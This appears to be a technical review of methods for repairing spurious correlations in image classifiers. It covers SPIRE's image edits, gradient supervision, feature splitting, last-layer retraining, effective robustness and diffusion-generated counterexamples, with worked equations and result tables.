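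SPIRE drops these requirements and keeps two conditions. The main object must be equally likely with and without the spurious one, and equal numbers of edited images must contain the main object and lack it. For a positive pattern, it takes images from Both, hides the spurious object in δ copies and hides the main object in another δ copies. This adds δ images to Just Main and δ to Just Spurious. Writing B, JM, JS and N for the original sizes of Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither, the condition is

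B / (B + JS + δ) = (JM + δ) / (JM + N + δ)

The left side is P(Main | Spurious) after the edits and the right side is P(Main | no Spurious). Multiplying out and cancelling gives a simpler form:

(JM + δ)(JS + δ) = B × N

As an invented example, take 1,000 images with 90 in Both, 10 in Just Main, 400 in Just Spurious and 500 in Neither. Before any editing, the main object appears in 18.4% of the images with the spurious object and 2.0% of those without it. The equation becomes

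(10 + δ)(400 + δ) = 45,000, or δ² + 410δ − 41,000 = 0

The positive solution is δ ≈ 83. Adding 83 images to each of the two splits brings both shares to 15.7% (90/573 and 93/593). Half of the 166 edited images contain the main object.

The approximate racket counts are 297, 3, 5,103 and 4,597 per 10,000 images, which gives δ ≈ 252. The number of racket images without people rises from 3 to 255, and all but three have a grey box. The network therefore learns what a racket looks like without a person almost entirely from boxed images, so there is good reason to worry about artifacts.

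Plumb and colleagues cap δ at the size of the smallest split they edit, so very rare pairs may not reach full independence. When they repaired the patterns found in all of COCO, they also tried fractions of the calculated δ from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, and picked the best fraction for each pattern by testing on held-out photographs.

For a negative pattern such as tie and cat, SPIRE pastes the spurious object into δ images from Just Main and δ from Neither. Just Main and Neither keep their original images, so the condition is

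(B + δ) / (B + JS + 2δ) = JM / (JM + N)

and the solution is δ = (JM × JS − B × N) / (N − JM). Rounded COCO rates give about 4 images with a tie and a cat per 10,000, 296 with only a tie, 396 with only a cat and 9,304 with neither. SPIRE would need to paste cats into only about nine tie images and nine others. Half the images with pasted cats contain a tie, so this rule avoids the informative artifacts of the 200-image example. It couldn't have fixed that example, though. Adding equal numbers to Both and Just Spurious can't raise P(Main | Spurious) above 50%, and P(Main | no Spurious) was 90%.

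### When an edit can't change the label

When the label is a scene, such as runway or street, hiding an airplane doesn't change the correct label, as hiding a racket would if the label were "racket". For scene labels, SPIRE hides the spurious object, here the airplane, in every image that has it and pastes it into every image that doesn't. Each label then has as many images with an airplane as without.

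Suppose 90 of 100 runway photographs and 10 of 100 street photographs show an airplane. After the edits, each label has 100 images with an airplane and 100 without. But 90 of the 100 grey boxes are in runway images, so a box now predicts a runway as accurately as an airplane did before. The rule makes the label independent of airplanes but fails at the second aim, and the network may learn to rely on the boxes instead.

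### Five competing methods

Plumb and colleagues also used the controlled experiment, with its 13 pairs of COCO objects and training sets of 2,000 images, to test repair methods. For these tests they used the eight pairs where a strong correlation had damaged the model, all with at least 100 test images in every split.

SPIRE was compared with the explanation penalties RRR and CDEP, random removal, gradient supervision, and feature splitting, which reserves half of a network's features for objects outside their usual context.

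Gradient supervision comes from Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. It uses pairs consisting of an image x₁ that contains an object and a copy x₀ from which someone has removed it. The difference d = x₁ − x₀ is the direction in which the object's score should rise. If g is the gradient of that score with respect to the input, the added loss is

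L = 1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖)

This is 0 when g and d point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When x₀ and x₁ are close together, the difference between their scores is roughly g · d. Aligning g with d should therefore make the score depend on the object rather than the surroundings, which are the same in both images. The method needs two extra backward passes for each batch.

Teney and colleagues tested it on COCO with inpainted copies. Their classifier took 2,048 numbers computed by an existing network as input instead of pixels. The table gives its mAP, in percent, on 3,361 original photographs, 3,361 edited ones, and the 614 of these edited photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in training.

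| Training | Original | Edited | Edited, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Original and edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With gradient supervision on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

The random pairs gave no benefit, so the gain depends on matching each image with its own edited copy. On the full set of edited images, though, most of the improvement came from simply adding edited images to the training data. The same inpainter made the training and test edits, so the network may have learned to recognise its patches.

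### Results of the benchmark

Plumb and colleagues report the results as curves averaged over the eight pairs and eight runs, without error bars. SPIRE produced the most accurate models on the balanced distribution whenever p was at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. When p was 0.4 or 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the patterns were weak.

Most of the competing methods helped with strong positive patterns (p ≥ 0.9). Only feature splitting also helped with negative patterns, though mildly. Random removal and gradient supervision made the models worse whenever p was below 0.9.

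SPIRE lowered accuracy on the splits where the spurious object had been helping and raised it by more on the others. For a positive pattern, this means accuracy fell on Both and rose by more on Just Main. SPIRE also shrank both gaps. Random removal reduced the hallucination gap too, but it lost more accuracy on images with the main object than it gained on images without it, probably because the extra images without the main object make "no" a better guess.

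The researchers tuned all the methods on a single case, bottle and person with p = 0.95. The best settings for this strong positive pattern may not suit a negative one, so both SPIRE and the competing methods might do better on negative patterns with separate tuning.

SPIRE's advantage might also have come from its grey boxes rather than its choice of which images to edit. To check this, Plumb and colleagues tested the augmentation rules of random removal and gradient supervision with the same grey boxes and without the gradient penalty. SPIRE still had the highest balanced accuracy and the smallest recall gap. The other two rules reduced the hallucination gap somewhat more, but usually lowered balanced accuracy too much.

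The gradient supervision rule is weak by itself because it only hides the main object. On the 200 images with p = 0.9, it would add 90 images to Just Spurious and 10 to Neither, but Just Main would still have only 10. All the edited images would lack the main object, so a grey box would always mean that the object is absent.

Another test measured how often each model changed its answer when a photograph was edited. The researchers tested SPIRE only with inpainting because it had trained on grey boxes, and it improved on the original model in nearly every case. RRR, CDEP, gradient supervision and feature splitting all made the models less likely to change their answer when a grey box covered the main object in an image from Both. A racket model would then more often report a racket that is no longer visible.

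### Grey boxes, inpainting and the last layer

The tuning case was also used to compare two ways to hide objects and two ways to retrain. Retraining adjusts either only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score, or every layer (full fine-tuning). The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over eight runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Hiding method | Last layer only | All layers |
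|---|---|---|
| Grey box | 70.4 (1.7) | 69.4 (1.3) |
| Inpainting | 70.2 (1.3) | 68.2 (1.4) |

With eight runs each, the difference between 70.4 and 70.2 is well within chance, so inpainting brought no measurable benefit here, although it takes more work. Inpainting filled only the object's outline, while the grey box covered the whole rectangle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realistic filling. The advantage of retraining only the last layer is clear with inpainting but uncertain with grey boxes.

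Later work supports the idea that retraining only the last layer can be enough. This can help when a network has already learned features of the real object but gives too much weight to the spurious ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this works. They trained networks on two image and two text datasets, then retrained the last layer on separate data. In both stages, they varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common groups' size.

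Retraining the last layer clearly raised accuracy on the worst-classified group only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data. With the same balance, it did about as well as training the whole network. Hill and colleagues' measurements didn't support their initial suspicion that the two-stage procedure had a special property. Their results suggest that SPIRE's benefit comes from the new mix of images, and that retraining the last layer is mainly a way to use that mix with little computation. They balanced their data with real examples, though, so they had no editing artifacts to deal with. On one of the text collections, groups of exactly equal size were not the best mix, which is another reason not to treat full balance as a fixed goal.

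### Combining the edit with the spurious object

Even when P(Main | Artifact) is 0.5, a network could still exploit the edits. In the 200-image example with p = 0.9, all 160 edited images belong to Just Main or Just Spurious. A network that could recognise edited images could predict a racket in them only when there is no person, and predict a racket in ordinary photographs only when there is one. It would be right on every edited image and on 90% of the originals without detecting rackets, and would depend on people in real photographs as much as before.

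Retraining only the last layer makes this harder. That layer computes a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of "edited" and "person" can't reverse the meaning of a person in edited images unless the earlier layers already provide a feature that combines the two. This could be one reason last-layer retraining did well, but Plumb and colleagues didn't test it. Ordinary overfitting could also have made full fine-tuning perform worse, since there were only 2,000 original images.

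The same weakness can arise with generated images. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers trained on data in which a patient's sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For each original image, the researchers added a generated one with the relationship between sex and disease reversed, which balanced the combined set. The classifiers improved at every level of bias tested. But a network that could tell generated X-rays from real ones could still use sex to predict disease, by applying the original relationship to real images and the reversed one to generated images.

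Edits can leave traces that people can't see. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examines photographs that have only been passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. This changes fine detail, textures and edges, and a classifier can learn to use those changes to tell the copies from the originals. A network may therefore easily recognise an edit that looks perfect to a person, so balancing artifacts across labels matters for realistic edits as well as for grey boxes.

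Another remedy is to penalise the network for using the edited pixels. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, start from photographs whose surroundings an image generator has changed. They compare each photograph with its original to find the edited pixels, then add the penalty

L = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

where M is 1 on the unedited object and 0 on the edited region, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score. This resembles the RRR penalty, but the edit supplies the mask, so nobody has to draw one.

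On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, a ResNet-50 scored 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited photographs, and 80.7% with both the edited photographs and the penalty. The penalty added much less on photographs of wild animals (83.5% to 84.4%) and on a task with 200 bird species (71.7% to 72.0%). Because the edited region is also the background, the penalty discourages the network from using either the background or the artifacts. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

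SPIRE records where it places each grey box, so it could use such a penalty without extra annotation. It would have to exempt pasted main objects, because the network should use those pixels.

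## SPIRE under distribution shift: unusual scenes, runways and skin lesions

In the experiments with 2,000 training images, each classifier had one planted pattern, but a classifier trained on all of COCO has many. Plumb and colleagues therefore also repaired the 29 patterns from their search, all in the same network. They kept the network's features and retrained only the part of the final layer that scores each affected main object. For objects with several patterns, such as ties, which are linked to both cats and people, they combined the edited images for every pattern.

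### Results on COCO and two other collections

They tested the repaired classifier on unedited COCO photographs and then, without retraining it, on two collections of unusual scenes, UnRel and SpatialSense. Shetty and colleagues had also used UnRel. SpatialSense is a 2019 dataset for testing whether programs recognise spatial relations between objects. It is "adversarially crowdsourced", meaning contributors looked for examples that a program would get wrong. On both collections, the mAP covers only classes that were the main object in at least one of the 29 patterns.

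| Measure | Before repair | SPIRE | Change | Standard deviation | Standard error | Feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mAP, COCO | 64.1 | 63.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 62.5 |
| Balanced AP, COCO | 46.2 | 47.3 | +1.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 44.7 |
| mAP, UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 | +2.4 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 39.6 |
| mAP, SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 18.6 |

The standard deviation shows how much SPIRE's change varied over eight trials. Dividing it by √8 gives the standard error, the uncertainty in the average change. The gains in balanced AP and on UnRel are five to six times their standard errors, so chance variation between trials can't explain them. The SpatialSense gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, slightly below the conventional significance threshold of 2.4 for eight trials. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact ratio could be on either side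 of that threshold.

These standard errors measure only the variation from retraining. All eight trials used the same test photographs, so the gains might be larger or smaller on a different set of unusual scenes.

Balanced AP rose for 21 of the 29 patterns. The recall gap shrank by 14.2% on average and the hallucination gap by 28.1%. Plumb and colleagues write that the gaps shrank for "24/29", which could mean 24 of the 29 patterns, or 24 patterns for the recall gap and all 29 for the hallucination gap.

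Feature splitting was the only competing method in this experiment. Its average recall gap grew by 9.7% and its average hallucination gap by 25.7%, although the median changes were reductions of 5.9% and 6.9%. It must therefore have widened the gaps for a few patterns by a lot. Random removal would have been a useful comparison, because Shetty and colleagues had used it to raise mAP on UnRel from 0.50 to 0.54. They used a different network and set of classes, so their result doesn't show which method is better.

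### How a gap can shrink without a better model

The racket's recall gap of 45.4 points is measured at a single threshold, where a racket counts as detected if the classifier's predicted probability exceeds 0.5. For rare objects, Plumb and colleagues average over thresholds. They plot the absolute size of the gap against recall on the balanced distribution and take the area under the curve. The percentage reductions refer to these averages.

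A model can reduce the recall gap by getting worse. The original classifier finds 86.6% of rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without them, or about 64% on the balanced distribution. If retraining lowered the first figure to 41.2%, the gap would disappear, but the classifier would find only 41.2% of rackets on the balanced distribution. Plumb and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the gaps can change much more than performance on the balanced distribution.

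For the racket, SPIRE cut the average recall gap by 31%. As intended, accuracy fell on Both and rose on Just Main. These changes nearly cancelled out, and balanced AP rose by only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. SPIRE made the classifier less dependent on people, but this experiment doesn't show that the classifier got better at finding rackets.

### Effective and relative robustness

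A classifier may do better on unusual photographs simply because it has become better at recognising objects in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate this general improvement from robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including seven test sets of unmodified photographs or video frames.

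Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Across models trained without any special attention to robustness, acc₁ predicts acc₂ closely, so Taori and colleagues fitted a baseline β to those models. On most of the shifts, β is a straight line after a logit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with ln(a / (1 − a)). The effective robustness of a model f is how far it exceeds the baseline:

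ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose a model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one. If standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test usually score 70% on the shifted one, the model's effective robustness is 5 points.

The other condition is relative robustness, which compares the altered model f′ with the original f on the shifted test:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive. Adversarially trained models show why one isn't enough. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, their average effective robustness was 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models trained this way had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These models were less accurate on the test than an ordinary ResNet-50, but by less than their lower accuracy on standard images would predict.

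Most methods gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Training on much larger and more varied collections was the main exception, but it helped inconsistently. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, one network trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million photographs lost 0.23.

### Does SPIRE meet both conditions?

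SPIRE has positive relative robustness on the balanced distribution and UnRel, and probably on SpatialSense. Plumb and colleagues argue that it also has effective robustness, because ordinary mAP fell and so can't account for the gains. The change in effective robustness is

ρ(f′) − ρ(f) = τ(f′) − [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

If β slopes upwards, a lower ordinary score makes the bracket negative, so effective robustness rises by more than τ. SPIRE meets both conditions.

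This argument depends on the slope of β, which Plumb and colleagues didn't measure. Classifiers that use people to find rackets could do better on ordinary COCO photographs and worse on the balanced distribution. In that case β would slope downwards, and a model could lose 0.4 points on the ordinary photographs and gain 1.1 on the balanced distribution by moving along the line, with no effective robustness. Feature splitting lowered both scores, which is consistent with an upward slope, but one other method isn't enough to estimate a baseline. To settle the question, one could train many ordinary classifiers on COCO, measure the ordinary and balanced AP of each, and check whether SPIRE lies above the trend.

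The distinction may not matter to a developer who expects images of rackets without people, since SPIRE improves the average score on the balanced distribution either way. It does matter for the broader claim that SPIRE succeeds where most methods in the 2020 benchmark failed.

### The benchmark's conclusions since 2020

Later work supports the conclusion that varied training data improves robustness. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, provided the first large gains. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the captions and the amount of data. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained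 one network on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with the usual labels. The captions made no difference to robustness, and the researchers attribute nearly all of CLIP's advantage to its more varied photographs.

Size alone does not seem to make models more robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images by gradually increasing amounts, finds that higher ordinary accuracy explains the advantage of larger models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.15 to 0.55 between size and robustness among models for analysing microscope images of tissue. It argues that this is because varied training data and network design matter more.

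A model's effective robustness depends on which test sets are used for the baseline. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out that ImageNet isn't the ordinary test set for a model that never trained on it. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on LAION, a web collection of captioned pictures. The LAION models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when the baseline used only ImageNet accuracy, and 0.00 when it also used accuracy on a LAION test set. Their accuracy on the shifted photographs is the same in both calculations, but in the second their ordinary accuracy predicts it.

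This could affect SPIRE too. Its edited training set differs from the ordinary COCO test set, so a baseline that uses only COCO accuracy may overstate SPIRE's effective robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which uses several of the same test sets, defines effective robustness differently, as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, so its values can't be compared with ρ.

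The upward slope is less universal than it seemed in 2020. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary and shifted performance are inversely related on several real datasets. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that a spurious correlation can bend the straight line into a moon shape. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reversed the slope in an experiment with coloured digits by combining a spurious colour cue with many wrong labels. The slope stayed positive when few labels were wrong.

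Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an upward slope over a whole test set can also hide a downward slope in part of it. They trained hundreds to thousands of models on each of several datasets, then used a program to search the shifted test set for images on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They used separate groups of models to choose the images and to test the result.

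In one test, the models had to recognise animals photographed by an automatic camera in a new location. The correlation between their accuracy on ordinary images and their accuracy on these photographs was 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs, but −0.77 over 1,000 of them. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over 55,000 of them. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the hardest images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

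The program searches for the most unfavourable images, so the results don't show the slope a user would see in practice. In PACS, a collection of objects in different artistic styles, the largest group of such images was only 6% of the shifted test set. But the balanced distribution also gives extra weight to images on which a spurious cue fails, so SPIRE could plausibly have a downward slope.

### Three extensions

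Plumb and colleagues also tried SPIRE on a scene classifier and on two tasks without object masks. In the table, the number after ± is the standard error of the change from the original model. The runway figures come from 16 trials and the others from eight.

| Task | Method | Ordinary AP | Balanced AP | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | none | 95.0 | 48.9 | – | – |
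| Runway | SPIRE | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 83.2 ± 1.8 | −82.1% | −75.5% |
| Runway | Feature splitting | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 47.8 ± 2.2 | −11.5% | +3.7% |
| Racket | none | 93.9 | 79.9 | – | – |
| Racket | SPIRE, with masks | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 80.5 ± 0.5 | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| Racket | SPIRE-R, without masks | 94.0 ± 0.2 | 81.0 ± 0.6 | −9.1% | −44.9% |
| Racket | Feature splitting | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | −10.4% | −22.3% |
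| Skin lesion | none | 78.3 | 71.0 | – | – |
| Skin lesion | SPIRE-EM | 78.8 ± 1.7 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| Skin lesion | Feature splitting | 70.7 ± 2.4 | 68.0 ± 1.3 | −31.3% | −61.0% |

### Runways and airplanes

COCO has no scene labels, so Plumb and colleagues used its captions. They labeled a photograph "runway" if its caption contained that word (1,134 training images) and "street" if it contained "street" (12,543). They left out photographs whose captions had both words or neither. Hiding the airplanes changed about half of the classifier's answers on runway photographs.

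The classifier had an AP of 95.0 on ordinary photographs but a balanced AP of only 48.9. A random ranking would score about 8, so the classifier had learned something about runways besides their association with airplanes, but it still relied on airplanes. SPIRE raised balanced AP by 34.3 points, far more than in any of the COCO object tests, and lowered ordinary AP by 2.2 points.

For scene labels, SPIRE's edits leave the grey boxes mostly in runway images, so the network could have learned to use the boxes instead of the airplanes. But the balanced AP is measured on unedited photographs, which have no boxes, so the network must have become better at recognising runways from other content. That content could be the runway itself, but grass or an airport building could also distinguish these photographs from streets.

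SPIRE helped the runway classifier more than the racket classifier, probably in large part because the runway classifier's score had dropped further to begin with. Before SPIRE, the runway classifier scored 46.1 points lower on the balanced distribution than on ordinary photographs, and SPIRE recovered about three quarters of that loss. The racket classifier scored only 14 points lower, and SPIRE recovered less than a twentieth of that.

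### Removing a person from the network's features

If nobody has outlined the people in a photograph, it may still be possible to remove them from the network's internal description of it. SPIRE-R does this with only a yes-or-no label for whether each photograph contains a person. It works on r, the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer:

1. Train a logistic regression to predict from r whether the photograph contains a person. It has weights w and a constant b, and its predicted probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·r + b)).
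2. If the photograph contains a person, repeatedly replace r with r − 0.1w until p is at most 0.0001.
3. If it doesn't, repeatedly replace r with r + 0.1w until p is at least 0.9999.

Each step changes w·r + b by 0.1‖w‖². As an invented example, suppose that ‖w‖² is 4 and that w·r + b is 3 for a photograph with a person, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. To lower the probability to 0.0001, w·r + b has to fall by 12.21, to −9.21. Each step lowers it by 0.4, so this takes 31 steps.

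The procedure always changes this logistic regression's prediction, but it doesn't remove all the information about the person from the network's features. Another classifier might still detect the person from other combinations of those features. Plumb and colleagues chose to change only the most obvious signal and suggest more thorough removal as future work. Pushing p so close to 0 or 1 may also produce feature lists unlike those of any real photograph.

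SPIRE-R reduced the hallucination gap by 44.9%, compared with 27.3% for the version with masks, but it reduced the recall gap by only 9.1%, compared with 31.3%. It therefore helped more with false alarms than with missed rackets. None of the three methods raised balanced AP by as much as twice its standard error, so the experiment can't rank them on that measure.

### Stickers beside skin lesions

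For skin lesions, Plumb and colleagues repeated the set-up of Rieger and colleagues, in which only photographs of benign lesions contained coloured stickers. The classifier learned a negative pattern, treating a sticker as evidence against cancer. Nobody had outlined the stickers, so Plumb and colleagues used SPIRE-EM (for "external model"), which finds them with another program.

The program divides each photograph into small segments, records the average colour of each, and groups these colours into nine clusters. A person looks at a few randomly chosen images from each cluster and decides whether the cluster represents stickers. The program then assigns each new segment to the cluster of the segments closest to it in colour. It found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked as stickers were stickers.

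SPIRE-EM raised balanced AP from 71.0 to 76.4, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in this result. There were too few photographs of malignant lesions with stickers for a test, so Plumb and colleagues created some by editing other photographs. The model had trained on similar edits, which may partly explain its higher score. The same problem affects the recall gap.

They argue that ordinary AP and the hallucination gap, which don't need the edited images, still show an improvement. But ordinary AP rose by only 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is no evidence of a change. The hallucination gap did shrink by 39.0%, but feature splitting shrank it by 61.0% while ordinary AP fell by 7.6 points, so in this experiment a smaller gap didn't mean better diagnosis.

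### How far the results generalise

All these experiments used ResNet18, a small network even in 2021. The method can work on any classifier, since it needs only predictions to find a pattern and edited images to repair it. Other networks may share many of the patterns. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet photographs sorted by how strongly they show spurious cues. For each class, it measured how much accuracy fell from the photographs with the strongest cues to those with the weakest. These drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Classes with serious problems in one network are therefore likely to have them in others, but this doesn't show that SPIRE's repairs would work equally well there.

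Another weakness is the size of the smallest test splits, which Plumb and colleagues topped up to 30 images with web photographs. On the balanced distribution, half the images of the main object come from Just Main, so if that split has only 30 images, each one accounts for 1.7 points of recall. Web photographs may also differ from COCO's in ways that affect the gap, such as having plainer backgrounds. The comparison between the original and repaired models is more reliable, because both were tested on the same photographs.

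SPIRE improves performance under shifts in the patterns it has treated. The tests on UnRel and SpatialSense covered only treated classes, so they don't show whether repairing one class also helps untreated ones. Because SPIRE retrains each class's part of the final layer separately, repairing the racket class leaves the scores of untreated classes unchanged.

Training that changes more of a model might also help with spurious cues that the training didn't include. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, on examples of many kinds of spurious cue. The more kinds the examples covered, the better the models did on kinds they hadn't been trained on. They also got worse on ordinary questions, and the paper suggests that they may have learned new shortcuts.

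Plumb and colleagues released their code, but there seem to be no published replications by other researchers and no later comparisons that include SPIRE.

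## Diffusion-generated images of objects outside their usual context

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) introduced feature splitting, the method that SPIRE was compared with on the whole of COCO. Later studies reuse its task of recognising 20 kinds of object with and without their usual companions. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) tries a different method, DecoupleGen, on this task. DecoupleGen uses an image generator to make new pictures of the object without its companion.

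### Twenty objects and their companions

The task uses COCO-Stuff, which labels COCO's photographs with background categories such as road and grass as well as objects, 171 categories in all. To choose the pairs, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the training photographs and computed a bias score on the rest:

bias(M, S) = (mean p(M) over images with M and S) / (mean p(M) over images with M but not S)

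Here p(M) is the predicted probability of the main object. A score of 1 means the classifier is equally confident with and without the companion. The bias in the SPIRE paper is a different quantity, computed from the labels alone. For each object, Singh and colleagues considered the categories that appear in at least 20% of its images and took the one with the highest score as the companion. They then kept the 20 objects with the highest scores.

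The scores range from 1.76 for cup and dining table to 339 for baseball glove and person. Skis and person score 2.28, and tennis racket and person 4.15. The baseball glove's score is high because its denominator is tiny. A probability can't exceed 1, so the classifier must have given gloves without people an average probability below 0.3%, and there were probably few such photographs.

Each object has two test sets. The "cooccur" set contains the photographs that show the object with its companion, and the "exclusive" set contains those that show the object without its companion. Both sets also include every test photograph that lacks the object. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt the experiments from scratch, report 984 photographs of skis with a person, nine of skis without a person and 39,511 without skis.

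The two scores aren't directly comparable, because average precision depends on how rare the object is. A random ranking would score about 2.4% on the cooccur test for skis and 0.02% on the exclusive test. A classifier that found skis equally well with and without people would therefore still score lower on the exclusive test. Comparing methods on the same test avoids this problem, but for skis the comparison depends on nine photographs.

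### How feature splitting works

Feature splitting divides the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 passes to its final layer into two halves, x_o and x_s, and the class score is the sum of their contributions:

ŷ = W_o · x_o + W_s · x_s

When a training photograph shows skis without a person, the method replaces x_s with its average over the last ten batches and leaves W_s unchanged, so the network can learn from this photograph only through x_o. It trains both halves as usual on all other photographs and uses both at test time.

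The training set has only 29 photographs of skis without people and 2,180 with them, so the method also gives more weight to the photographs without people. The weight is the square root of the larger count divided by the smaller, with a minimum of 3. For skis it is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

Singh and colleagues report that exclusive mAP rose from 24.5 to 28.8 while cooccur mAP barely changed (66.2 to 66.0). Three classes accounted for about three quarters of the net gain: skis (2.8 to 27.0), skateboards (14.8 to 34.4) and baseball gloves (12.3 to 34.0). Seven of the 20 classes got worse. Kim and colleagues obtained a similar overall improvement, from 23.9 to 28.1. Feature splitting alone scored only 23.6 and the extra weight alone scored 24.0, so the method needs both parts.

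### Why the skis float

Neither part of feature splitting adds photographs of skis without people. Inpainting can supply them, but it changes only the pixels under the mask. If the mask covers a skier mid-jump, the skis are left hanging in the air. Liang and colleagues show the same fault with a wine glass that someone had been holding. A believable picture would need the glass on a table or the skis on the snow, which means moving the object the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

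Research on image editing treats removing an object along with its traces in the scene as a separate problem. *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a dog on a walk, where removing the dog should also remove its leash, shadow and footprints. *VOID* (2026) reports that existing video methods can correct shadows and reflections but fail when the removed object had collided with something.

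Generating a whole new image avoids floating objects. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt, until an image appears. But a prompt such as "a photo of skis" tends to produce a large, clear object in a simple scene, unlike the cluttered photographs in COCO.

### Tuning the generator on one photograph

DecoupleGen keeps the look of a COCO photograph by teaching the generator a new word for its surroundings. It adapts a technique that Avrahami, Aberman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Break-A-Scene*, and works as follows for a photograph of a person with a handbag:

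1. COCO's outlines divide the photograph into the handbag, the person and everything else. Each region gets a new word, which at first has no useful meaning to the generator.
2. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2, practises removing noise from the photograph, with the new words as its prompt. The masked reconstruction loss counts its errors only inside the regions that the words stand for.
3. A second loss uses the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. It penalises the squared difference between a word's map and its region. Without this loss, as Avrahami and colleagues found, the word for one object also responds to the other.
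4. A new prompt combines the learned background word with the ordinary word "handbag". Other prompts replace the person with something else, such as a dog.
5. A segmentation program labels the result. DecoupleGen keeps the picture only if it contains a handbag and no person.

Steps 2 and 3 run in two phases. The first trains only the new words. The second also adjusts the generator's weights, because the words alone can't reproduce a scene accurately. It does so at a hundredth of the rate, because heavy training on one photograph would make the generator unresponsive to new prompts.

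### Results on COCO-Stuff

Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the original photographs plus generated images. The set of 18,000 generated images has as many images for each class as there are real photographs showing the object with its companion. The set of 96,000 contains every generated image that passed the filter. The table gives mAP in percent on real photographs, with the paper's error bars.

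| Method | Added images | Exclusive | Cooccur | 60 other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 24.10 ± 0.13 | 64.80 ± 0.08 | 72.54 |
| Feature splitting | 0 | 26.76 ± 0.52 | 64.10 ± 0.01 | 72.39 |
| Weighted loss | 0 | 28.21 ± 0.15 | 59.89 ± 0.16 | 72.13 |
| Generation from a class prompt | 18,000 | 23.90 ± 0.40 | 64.87 ± 0.15 | 72.44 |
| Inpainting | 18,000 | 25.34 ± 1.13 | 64.77 ± 0.09 | 72.61 |
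| DecoupleGen, no filter | 18,000 | 25.73 ± 0.04 | 65.18 ± 0.15 | 72.72 |
| DecoupleGen | 18,000 | 27.20 ± 0.32 | 65.56 ± 0.04 | 73.09 |
| DecoupleGen | 96,000 | 29.52 ± 0.21 | 66.43 ± 0.04 | 73.52 |

The weighted loss weights errors on an object ten times as heavily when its companion is absent. It beats DecoupleGen's smaller set on the exclusive test without generating any images, but loses almost five points on the cooccur test. With 96,000 images, DecoupleGen beats the weighted loss on both tests.

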